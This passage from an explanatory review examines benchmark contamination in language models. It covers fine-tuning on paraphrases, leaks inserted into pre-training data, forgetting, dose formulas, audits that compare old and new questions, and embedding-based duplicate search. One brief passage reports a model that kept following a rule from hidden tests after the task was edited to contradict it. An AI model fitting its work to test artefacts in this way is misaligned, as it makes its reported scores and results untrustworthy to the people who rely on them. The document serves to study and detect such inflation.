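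One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, which is not statistically significant.

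A second experiment suggests that practice with the format, rather than leaked questions, is the main cause on MMLU. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no lead under the usual scoring, which selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats. When the researchers scored MMLU by the most likely continuation, the newer models' lead almost disappeared, so these models were better at multiple-choice tests but did not necessarily know more.

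Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this with the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, at 2,340 metres, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organizers did not ban altitude training, and it became common. By analogy, they propose giving every model the same practice before a comparison. This makes comparisons fairer without anyone having to decide which past training was legitimate. It does not remove contamination, because a model that has memorized the test answers may keep its advantage after all models have had the same practice. The models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, and developers may now include so much practice material that a further round changes little.

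Spiesberger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own project. Benchmarks traditionally measure how well a model handles problems outside its training data, but developers may instead want to include every common task in that data. If a model does people's work well, it may not matter that it has practised on very similar work, in which case semantic duplicates of common tasks are good training data.

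The researchers accept the point but give two replies. First, developers who take this approach should say so, because people usually interpret a test score on the assumption that training and test data are strictly separate. It is hard to see a good argument against this, since it requires only honest labelling. Second, even a model that perfectly fills the gaps between its training examples may not do as well on problems outside the range those examples cover. Their experiments don't settle this, because the control benchmarks for MuSR and ZebraLogic were poor measures of transfer.

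How much the objection weakens the case against soft contamination depends on why people use the benchmark. MBPP consists of small programming tasks that people want done, and a model trained on many versions of them can do them. The gain on HumanEval suggests it can also do others. Hardly anyone needs a model to solve computer-generated murder mysteries like those in MuSR. People use MuSR because a good score is supposed to indicate careful reasoning about long texts in general. A developer whose model gained 20 points from training on such stories would have to show an improvement on other long texts before the higher score meant much.

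## Whether leaks in pre-training data still affect the finished model

Fine-tuning on reworded test questions can raise scores by tens of points, but those questions make up much of the fine-tuning data, and the model sees them just before the test. In pre-training, a leaked question is perhaps a hundred tokens among trillions, and the model trains on much more text afterward. To measure how much of the effect remains, researchers insert a known number of copies of some test questions into pre-training data and compare the model's scores on those questions with its scores on questions they held out.

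### Copies, model size and training length

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and deleted near-duplicates, so that no held-out question would have a close match in the training data. They held out 10,000 questions and inserted the rest into web text, between 4 and 144 times each. In the runs below, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommends for a fixed amount of computation.

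| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies added 6 points for the smallest model and almost 16 for the two largest. The copies had more effect on the largest model than on the smallest even though they were far more diluted, since the largest trained on about thirteen times as much text. The researchers estimate from the 774-million-parameter result that a single copy could add as much as 3 points.

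More training text weakens the effect when the model stays the same size. For the smallest model, twelve copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at fifteen times the Chinchilla ratio.

A leak usually raises a benchmark score more if it includes the answer. In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on 3.3 billion tokens, three times for each version of the data. On SQuAD, scored out of 100 by word overlap with the correct answer, one copy of the test inputs raised the score from 9.1 to 9.8, and one copy with prompts and answers raised it to 11.5. On MMLU every version scored about 23%, slightly worse than guessing, so that test could show little about the effect of leaks. Jiang and colleagues also found that scores on three benchmarks peaked at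 around ten copies and then fell, in some cases below the clean model's. Bordt and colleagues saw no such decline, even at 144 copies.

### Forgetting

To see why extra text weakens a leak, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies of the leaked questions into one early stretch of a small model's training, then continued with clean text. After 2.5 billion more tokens, the model still did better on the leaked questions than on held-out ones. After 12.5 billion, it did no better, even on questions it had seen 144 times. Part of the advantage remained when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text.

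They ran a similar test on OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series. Inserting four benchmarks four times each at an intermediate checkpoint raised scores by 17 points on average. They then ran 13% of the remaining training, which removed 87% of the gain. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

Part of the explanation is weight decay. At every step, the usual training algorithm shrinks all the model's weights slightly, including whatever earlier examples contributed to them. If γᵢ is the learning rate at step i and λ is the weight-decay setting, the fraction of an update from step s that is still in the weights at step t is

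w(s, t) = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) ⋯ (1 − γₜλ)

With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0003, this fraction falls to 1% after about 150,000 steps. In the experiments, the models forgot faster than the formula predicts, so Bordt and colleagues use it as a rough guide to training runs too large for them to repeat. They estimate that by the end of training, OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model the first 10%. These estimates are heuristic because early examples also influence the model indirectly, by changing what it learns later.

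According to the formula, most of Llama 3's training data still has some direct influence on the finished model. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, so if it trained on the 15 trillion tokens reported for the family, it saw about 37 tokens per parameter. That is less than twice the Chinchilla ratio and well below the ratio at which leaked questions stopped affecting the small model. Smaller models usually train on many more tokens per parameter.

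The timing of a leak also matters. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models on the same web text, adding test questions and other passages to the data of one model in each pair. In runs with one billion parameters, a model given all the inserted text in the first quarter of training had not memorized it by the end. Putting all of it in the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading it throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly through training, but they compared questions whose positions differed by chance and did not move all the copies to the start or end of training.

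The result that 144 copies can be forgotten comes from a run in which every copy appeared early in training, whereas a real leak may recur throughout the corpus. *Hubble*'s one-billion-parameter model was trained on 500 billion tokens, about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026), which reanalyses the *Hubble* models, still finds large effects in that model for the most heavily duplicated questions.

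When test questions enter during mid-training or post-training, little training remains to weaken their effect. The *Gaperon* team deliberately mixed benchmark test items into the last stage of an 8-billion-parameter model's training. The model's average score rose to the level of leading models of the time, though each further increase in contamination raised it by less. This supports the Olmo 3 team's decision to prioritize the later stages when filtering its data.

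### Dose

These results seem to conflict, since a few copies can add 15 points in one run and a hundred can add nothing in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, explain this by the model's capacity and its incentive to memorize. Capacity is the number of parameters. The incentive is how much the model can reduce its training loss, its average error in predicting the next token, by memorizing the test. The researchers relate the benchmark score to a dose, the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark. With R copies of a benchmark of B tokens in a corpus of D tokens,

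dose = R × B / D

If the training data grows tenfold while the number of leaked copies stays the same, their share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. Model size then determines how strongly that share affects the benchmark score.

A copy of a benchmark makes up a much larger share of the training data in these experiments than it would in commercial training. The 10,000 questions in one of Bordt and colleagues' sets amount to about half a million tokens, so one copy is 0.003% of the 15.5 billion tokens on which the 774-million-parameter model trained. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, reaching the same share would take almost 1,000 copies. But commercial models are also much larger, and larger models respond to smaller amounts of contamination, so nobody can work out from these runs how many copies would matter in a commercial model.

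The *Hubble* models extend the pattern to 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues inserted each test question a randomly chosen number of times (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256), so differences in question difficulty should not bias the comparison. At 100 billion training tokens, a single copy measurably raised accuracy on three benchmarks. At 500 billion tokens, the same degree of memorization required more copies. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* found that chance differences in difficulty could shift the scores over a range about as large as the effect of four copies, so the results for small numbers of copies call for caution.

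### Tests that require a written solution

A model only has to prefer the right option in a multiple-choice test, but it may have to reproduce hundreds of tokens to benefit from a leaked mathematics solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Models trained on ten copies or fewer scored about as badly as those trained on none, but scores jumped close to the maximum at around 100 copies.

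These are very high levels of contamination. The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, and the largest model trained on about 6.9 billion, so 100 copies of the test set made up about 2% of its training data. For the smallest model, they made up about 20%.

The researchers also fitted a formula for the loss on the test set:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the computation spent on training, about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, and R is the number of copies. E(R) is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and it falls from 3.59 with no copies to 0.03 with 316. Even with one copy, almost all the models had a lower loss than the formula predicts for a clean model with unlimited computation. But the loss measures how well the model predicts the reference solutions, and one copy hardly changed the share of problems solved. A leak can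 therefore clearly lower a model's loss with little effect on its benchmark score.

Fine-tuning and random sampling both reduced the gain from contamination. Fine-tuning on MATH's training split lowered the test loss of models that had seen few copies but raised it for models that had seen more than ten. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the heavily contaminated models lost memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. The effect is greatest for long solutions, because the model can deviate from the memorized text at every token. If it picks the memorized token 99% of the time, it reproduces a 400-token solution in full in only about 2% of attempts.

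### Exact copies and altered copies

All the gains above come from exact copies, which an n-gram filter can find. Bordt and colleagues left out reworded questions because they thought their models were too small to use related text, so they may have underestimated the effect on larger models.

Some researchers trained models on exact copies of test questions, then altered the test. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed the numbers, their contaminated models solved almost none of them. On WinoGrande, where the model decides which person or thing a sentence refers to, the *Hubble* models did worse on leaked questions than on unseen ones if the test used a different format from the leaked copy. In these runs the models had mostly memorized strings. But even the models trained without the leaked problems solved at most 0.04% of the reworded MATH problems, and a model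 that can't do competition mathematics has no method to transfer from one wording to another.

In the reverse case, soft contamination, the training data contains the altered version and the test uses the original. In *Hubble*, Wei and colleagues tested this directly by training models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, replacing the copies of each MMLU question with the same number of different paraphrases. Both models scored at chance on the original questions.

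That is the best evidence so far that paraphrases in pre-training data do little, but the models were poorly suited to the test. After training on 100 billion tokens, the clean 8-billion-parameter model scored only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. It scored 54% after 500 billion tokens, but the team did not repeat the paraphrase experiment at that length. The Llama models that gained so much from fine-tuning on paraphrases scored 45% or more before fine-tuning.

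Other results from *Hubble* suggest that altered text can affect the finished model. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model identified personal details more accurately after training on many paraphrases of an invented biography than after training on many exact copies. The different wordings seem to have helped it connect the facts to the person. An unplanned overlap in ELLie, a test of sentences that leave words out, also suggests that altered text has an effect. Several ELLie items share a first sentence and differ only in the question that follows, which the team noticed only after training. Clean models scored near zero on ELLie, while contaminated models scored above 50% even on items that had never been in their data. Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format.

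In a smaller setting, Palavalli and colleagues continued the pre-training of GPT-2 Large on test data, using verbatim copies as well as versions with added noise, missing parts or a different format. Other text from the same domain helped about as much as the test data did, so much of the gain may reflect familiarity with the kind of task. The leak came at the end of training, so no later training could weaken its effect.

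The dose formula gives another reason not to apply the results on exact copies to semantic duplicates. If a test file leaks once, doubling the corpus halves the dose. But people keep writing beginners' programming exercises, and some happen to match MBPP tasks, so doubling the corpus roughly doubles the number of duplicates and leaves the dose about the same. These duplicates also appear throughout training, so the model trains on new ones as it forgets old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates of every MBPP task in Olmo 3's data, and for tasks this common, neither dilution nor forgetting would remove the effect. Semantic duplicates of long and unusual problems, such as a murder mystery in MuSR, should be rare enough to behave more like a single leak.

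### Removing the matches and retraining

Researchers can also delete suspected leaks from a corpus and retrain the model. DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering web text, did this for MMLU, and the score rose from 51.8% to 52.7%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 0.6 points, before counting the variation between training runs. The rise is probably due to chance, and the comparison could have missed a real drop of one point.

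Kim and colleagues ran a similar check for another purpose. They selected the 20% of a web corpus whose word frequencies best matched seven benchmarks and trained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on it. The model scored 4.13 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on randomly chosen documents. To test whether leaked questions explained the lead, they removed the documents that their 13-gram scan had flagged, selected again and retrained. The lead was still 3.40 points, so literal copies explain at most a small part of the original lead. But a paraphrase of a test question uses much of the same vocabulary, so the selection would favour paraphrases too, and the 13-gram scan would leave them in.

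If retraining a model on n-gram-filtered data leaves its benchmark score unchanged, either the leaks had hardly any effect, or the influential content survived the filter and both the original and retrained models trained on it. OpenAI faced a related ambiguity in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about as well on the apparently clean part of most benchmarks as on the full benchmarks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* concludes that either the matching method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect. It does not consider that the training data might have contained reworded copies of the "clean" questions.

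Dose calculations favour the first explanation, at least for rare literal leaks in large corpora. Tests of the filters support the second, since the usual filters missed most known semantic duplicates. Liu and colleagues had found a similar problem in their deletion experiment, where the retrained model could still complete many deleted passages from the near-copies that remained. Jiang and colleagues filtered their corpus using the n-gram definitions from Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 2 reports, retrained their model, and concluded that these definitions do not identify contamination adequately.

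Estimates from finished models do not settle the question either. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses 8-gram overlap to estimate how much contamination raised each score. The estimated gains reach 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, 52% of items count as contaminated, but the estimated gain is virtually zero. These estimates may be misleading because questions with matches may simply be easier, which *Gaperon* could not rule out for HellaSwag's WikiHow items. If the HellaSwag figure is right, leaks matter a great deal even after training on trillions of tokens.

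### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would add a version of the corpus that also excludes semantic duplicates. Deleting those also removes useful practice, so the experiment needs a control that loses the same amount of similar but non-duplicate text. The two explanations then predict different scores.

| Training data | If leaks hardly matter | If the n-gram filter misses what matters |
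|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Exact matches removed | Same as baseline | About the same as baseline |
| Semantic duplicates removed too | Same as the control | Lower than the control |
| Control: exact matches and similar non-duplicates removed | About baseline, or slightly lower | About baseline, or slightly lower |

Another run should add paraphrases to the filtered corpus in several known amounts. Without this run, equal scores could mean that the model was too weak to benefit from paraphrases, as may have happened with *Hubble* on MMLU.

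The researchers could also remove duplicates for a random half of the test items and leave them in for the other half. They would test the same model on both halves, so differences between training runs would matter less. Comparing the two scores would detect memorized answers but miss a broader gain like the one from fine-tuning on MuSR stories, which was equal on both halves. Measuring such a gain requires a separate model trained without duplicates of any test item.

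Cost is the main obstacle, but not every version has to be trained from scratch. *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), a study of contamination in machine translation, trained one baseline model and branched each contaminated version from a checkpoint. This cut the total training budget by 53.6% and reduced chance differences between the versions. In a removal experiment, the data used in the shared part of training would already have to be free of duplicates, or every branch would have trained on them.

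Developers could build part of the experiment into ordinary training. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers deliberately insert a few test items at known rates and use them to calibrate a detector of memorized items. In simulations with the *Hubble* models, simple detectors needed only about ten inserted items for calibration. The detectors were almost perfect for items inserted 64 or 256 times, but little better than chance for items inserted once. The proposal uses exact copies and treats any benefit to other test items as legitimate generalization. To measure soft contamination, developers would have to insert paraphrases instead and test the model on the originals.

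## Estimating score inflation by comparing old and new questions

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can neither search it for duplicates nor retrain the model without them. They can still test the model. If it does better on a benchmark's published questions than on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, contamination may explain the gap. For a model that scores S_old on the published questions and S_new on the new ones,

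S_old − S_new = inflation + difference in difficulty

The last term is the gap that a model with no exposure to the benchmark would show. Researchers observe only the left-hand side, so they have to make the new questions as hard as the old ones or measure how much harder they are.

### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

The best-known comparison of this kind is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The researchers hired people to write GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and, without help from a language model, wrote a new one that took as many. Other people then solved every problem without seeing the intended solution. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the reviews. The researchers dropped 170 of these so that the answers were about as large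 as GSM8K's, because models do worse with large numbers.

Several checks compared the difficulty of GSM1k and GSM8K. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, people identified the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 problems in 15 minutes on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k. With only 14 people per test, a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's release scored about the same on both sets, but such weak models solve few problems from either.

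The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. Each test has more than 1,200 problems, so the gap between two scores near 75% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and 8 points is far more than chance would explain. These models had not simply memorized answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

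The leading models of the time had almost no gap between their scores on old and new questions. Either their developers had filtered the training data more carefully, or the models were strong enough to solve the problems without leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. High scores also limit the size of the gap, since a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from a leak.

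### When the new questions are harder

Paraphrasing old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it can change their difficulty. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, reanalysed the answers of 47 public models and 74 versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions. On HellaSwag, clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrased questions than on the originals. HellaSwag's wrong endings are designed to mislead models, and paraphrasing them made the questions harder for every model. Without a clean model for comparison, this gap would look like severe contamination.

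Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract the gap between a clean Llama 2 model's scores on the original wording and on paraphrases. After this correction, models trained on the test questions scored 18.7 points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, while models trained only on the benchmarks' official training splits scored 1.2 points lower. The correction is convincing for these fine-tuned models because their clean version is available. For the 47 public models, it relies on the assumption that paraphrasing makes questions harder by the same amount as for Llama 2.

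A recent comparison of coding agents has no such correction. MaxxBench, by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and updates the tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison on two 2026 models.

| | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
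| Original tasks solved | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| Modified tasks solved | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Loss in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

If the two sets of tasks were unrelated, each drop in score would have a standard error of 6 to 7 points. The real standard error is probably smaller because every modified task has a matching original, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance. But adding a requirement may make a task harder for any model. Scores fell by similar amounts for two models from different developers, which could happen if the modified tasks were harder or if both models had been trained on similar material.

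A model that remembers the original solution may also submit it for the modified task and fail where it could otherwise have succeeded. Kimi K3.1 made this sort of error on Terminal-Bench when it kept following a rule from the hidden tests after researchers had edited the task to contradict that rule. In such cases the score drops by more than the original score was inflated.

The comparison is even less exact when the new questions come from a different benchmark. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites leaks and flawed tests as reasons to drop that benchmark, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The drop in a model's score from Verified to Pro would measure inflation only if the two sets of tasks were equally hard.

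### Negative controls in CleanScore

A negative control is a comparison in which the suspected cause cannot be at work. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, use one to measure the effect of rewording. They write two paraphrases of each public question, keeping its numbers, facts and answer. Let O be 1 if the model answers the original correctly and 0 if not, and let F₁ and F₂ be the same for the paraphrases. The advantage of the original wording for that question is

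D = O − (F₁ + F₂)/2

The average of D over all questions is the benchmark's gap. The researchers also wrote 60 arithmetic problems and 40 science questions that had never been public, and paraphrased those too. No model could have seen them, so any gap between the originals and their paraphrases comes from the rewording. Subtracting this control gap from the benchmark's gap gives an estimate of the leak's effect. Rewording may affect the benchmark slightly differently from the new questions, so the researchers widened the resulting interval, by 2 points each way in the main analysis.

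On GSM8K, for example, Phi-3-mini had a gap of 1.8 points on the public questions and 0.8 on the control questions, leaving an effect of about 1 point. Opoku and Banahene found no clear advantage for the public wording in any of five small open models, on either GSM8K or ARC-Challenge. But the control sets were small, and even the narrowest of the ten final intervals was 23 points wide. When they simulated a true advantage of ten points, their rule for declaring contamination detected it in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

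The researchers then contaminated models on purpose to see what the audit would miss. They fine-tuned four small models on the exact wording of 100 GSM8K questions and left another 100 out. Fine-tuning changed scores on both groups, so they measured the change on leaked questions minus the change on the others. (In one run, a model lost 34 points on the questions left out, so part of its apparent gain came from leaked questions escaping the general decline.)

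Averaged over four runs of each model, the leak added 25 points on the original wording and 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. The audit compares originals with paraphrases, so it would measure only the difference, about 6 points, and miss roughly 76% of the leak's effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%). One model, StableLM 2, gained slightly more on the paraphrases than on the originals, so its gap was negative. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and the leak was concentrated, so the missed share could be different in a large commercial model.

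The first attempt to repeat this on ARC-Challenge failed. The training examples gave the letter of the correct option, but the scoring method compared the probabilities of the option texts without showing the model a lettered list. The model learned to favour whichever option came first in the original list. Its accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions and rose by 4 on the others. The training loss had dropped from 1.01 to 0.16, which looked like successful learning. The researchers caught the problem because they had decided beforehand to count the experiment only if the leaked questions gained at least 5 points relative to the others.

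In the corrected study, the training examples contained the text of the right answer instead of its letter. The leak now added 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the paraphrases, so the audit's gap was −2 points. The ARC paraphrases reworded only the question and kept the answer options, so a model that had memorized the answer text could find it in both versions. When the researchers reworded the options as well, about 20 points of the gain remained, averaged over four runs. A run without any leak produced differences of at most 2 points, so fine-tuning alone does not explain these gains. (The plan for the failed study had ruled out further ARC experiments. Opoku and Banahene disclose this and argue that the fault was in the setup.)

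Comparing scores on the originals with scores on entirely new questions avoids much of this problem. Some of the Llama 2 models that Xiao and Cheng reanalysed had trained on paraphrases of the test. These models scored 9.1 points lower on the originals than on the paraphrases, so comparing the two would never flag them. But they scored 33.4 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly generated questions. These figures imply that training on paraphrases gave the models an advantage of about 24 points on the originals over new questions. A test like GSM1k could therefore detect some soft contamination that a paraphrase audit misses.

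Inflated scores do not necessarily change which model ranks higher. Xiao and Cheng ranked the 47 public models by their scores on original questions and on paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. With new questions, the correlation was 0.972, which is better evidence because much of the inflation from a leak carries over to paraphrases. These are older models, from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and their contamination seems to have been either small or similar across models.

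### Rescoring without the flagged questions

Researchers can also keep the old questions and compare the ones that seem to have leaked with the rest. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* defines the estimated performance gain as

gain = score on all questions − score on unflagged questions

Suppose a model answers 95% of 40 flagged questions correctly and 70% of 60 unflagged ones. Its overall score is 80%, so the estimated gain over its unflagged score is 10 points.

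The paper's method, ConTAM, uses this gain to judge measures of text overlap, on the principle that a good measure flags the questions on which models have an unfair advantage. For each measure, the researchers try many thresholds and choose the one with the highest

z = gain / (σ/√N)

where N is the number of unflagged questions and σ is the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions. They compared four measures on 13 benchmarks, using seven models from two older families, Llama 1 and Pythia.

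The most reliable measure counts only the longest run of tokens that a question shares with the training data. It detected significant gains on ten benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and MBPP, where the other three measures detected none. Those three add up all the matches in a question, so a few stock phrases from unrelated documents, such as "to make every square inch of the", can give a clean question a high contamination score. Overlap alone does not prove inflation, since on two benchmarks the measures flagged up to about half of the questions, but no model did significantly better because of the overlap.

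For the largest Llama 1 model, the estimated gains reached 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures may be too high, because flagged questions may be easier and because choosing the threshold with the strongest effect also favors chance differences. Semantic duplicates lower the estimates, because paraphrases in the training data can also inflate scores on unflagged questions.

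ConTAM requires access to the training data. For models whose data is private, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* flags the questions that the model itself writes out word for word, with their answers. It then counts every flagged question as wrong:

Anti-Hack score = correct answers to unflagged questions / number of all questions

The table gives averages over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Original score | Anti-Hack score |
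|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE's model drops from first place to last, but its loss of 16.6 points is a penalty rather than an estimate of inflation, because the model gets no credit for recited questions it could have solved anyway. On GSM8K its score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it had recited 80.1% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 19.9%. It solved about 86% of the questions it had not recited, so ConTAM's formula would give a gain of about 5 points instead of 74. On HumanEval the model recited 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six, so the formula would give a gain of zero.

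Those lower figures are probably too low, because a training set that contained most of a test file probably contained the rest of it too, including the unflagged questions. The true inflation could lie anywhere in the wide range between the two calculations.

The Anti-Hack score also misses reworded text, as an n-gram filter does, because it counts only verbatim recall, allowing for differences in capitals and spacing. ERNIE's model lost 96 points on HumanEval but could lose at most about 6 on HumanEval+, which pairs the same problems with new reference solutions. A model trained only on paraphrases might lose nothing.

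Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that coding leaderboards should publish their leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. That would expose cases like ERNIE's. But if the checks detect only matching text, the subset may still contain many questions that the model has seen in different wording.

### What a gap cannot tell

We cannot tell what caused a gap between scores on old and new questions from its size alone, even if it is measured accurately, because exact leaks, semantic duplicates and deliberate practice on the benchmark's format can all raise scores on old questions more than on new ones.

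Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate memorization by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps between their scores on the old and new questions, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps but assigned the text a relatively low probability. The researchers suspect that it learned about GSM8K's solutions indirectly, from the reward model that scored its work during training. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but almost no gap. Developers can also widen a gap without any leak, by collecting training data that resembles the benchmark or by choosing the checkpoint that scores best on it.

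Which of these causes a gap includes depends on the new questions.

| Originals compared with | Exact leaks | Semantic duplicates | Practice on the format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | Only the part tied to the wording | Mostly missed | Mostly missed |
| New questions of the same kind | Included, if the gain is specific to the leaked questions | Included, if the gain is specific to the duplicated questions | Mostly missed |
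| Modified or differently built tasks | Included | Included | Included where the practice does not carry over |

A comparison with new questions would have missed Olmo 3's 20-point gain on MuSR, because the gain was equally large for stories without duplicates in the fine-tuning data. An outsider who wrote new mysteries of the same type would probably have found that the model scored about as well on them, and concluded that the original score was sound. To find out whether such a gain is limited to one type of question, researchers have to test the model on a different but related benchmark, as the fine-tuning studies did with their controls.

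## Embedding similarity as a replacement

Developers who have the training data can search it for texts that mean the same as a test question, even if the wording differs, instead of inferring contamination from test scores. They usually do this by comparing the texts' embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. This search finds many paraphrases that n-gram filters miss, but it also flags a lot of clean text that merely resembles the benchmark.

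### How the search works

The program first cuts long texts into chunks, because a single vector for a whole web page would mostly reflect the rest of the page, not one test question quoted in it. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, NVIDIA used 512-byte chunks, each starting 256 bytes after the previous one, so any passage of up to 256 bytes (about forty English words) lies entirely within at least one chunk.

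Next, an embedding model computes a vector for every chunk and every benchmark item. The program compares two vectors a and b, each with m numbers, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₘbₘ) / (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the training text and the test question both have several chunks, NVIDIA uses the highest similarity between any training chunk and any test chunk.

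The program then retrieves each item's nearest neighbours, the chunks most similar to it. The simplest filter deletes every training text whose similarity to any benchmark item reaches a fixed threshold, such as 0.8.

Embedding similarity takes far more computation than n-gram matching because every training text has to pass through a neural network once. Each comparison afterwards takes little computation, but Spiesberger and colleagues had to compare each test item with about 350 million texts. They spent two days computing embeddings on eight GPUs, mostly for 1% samples of Olmo 3's pre-training and mid-training data. Embedding those datasets in full would therefore take more than six months on the same hardware.

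### Why similar topics also score high

Embedding models typically learn from pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its translation. Training moves the vectors of each pair closer and pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart. The two versions of the problem about Janet's ducks share no 8-gram, but they describe the same situation and require solving for the same quantity, so a good embedding model should place them close together.

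Two texts can also have similar embeddings because they share a subject, a format or a style. The problems about Emil's and Diane's families are both short age puzzles with almost the same structure. Their numbers and answers differ, but numbers are a small part of the text, and ordinary embedding training does little to separate the two problems. A single similarity score therefore cannot show whether two texts pose the same problem or only the same kind of problem.

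The scale of similarity scores also varies between models. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019), a study of the vectors that language models assign to words, gives the extreme example of a model in which randomly chosen words have an average similarity of 0.99. In that model, two words with a similarity of 0.95 would be unusually different. The study therefore subtracts the average similarity of randomly chosen words from its measurements.

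Software engineers have met the same problem when searching for reused code. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each embedding model and reports a 1.73-fold spread between models. Its method needs no hand-labelled examples. It tries 200 thresholds and picks the highest one that keeps every pair approved by four other checks, which test whether two functions are compatible with the same hardware. A developer looking for paraphrased test questions has no such independent checks, so has to label some pairs to find a suitable threshold.

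### Tests on paraphrases and translations in 2023

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested embedding search on questions from three MMLU subjects. For each test, they combined 100 pairs of a question and its reworded version with 100 random pairs. They used two small embedding models, one for English and one for many languages, and flagged pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5. They reported F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

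F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

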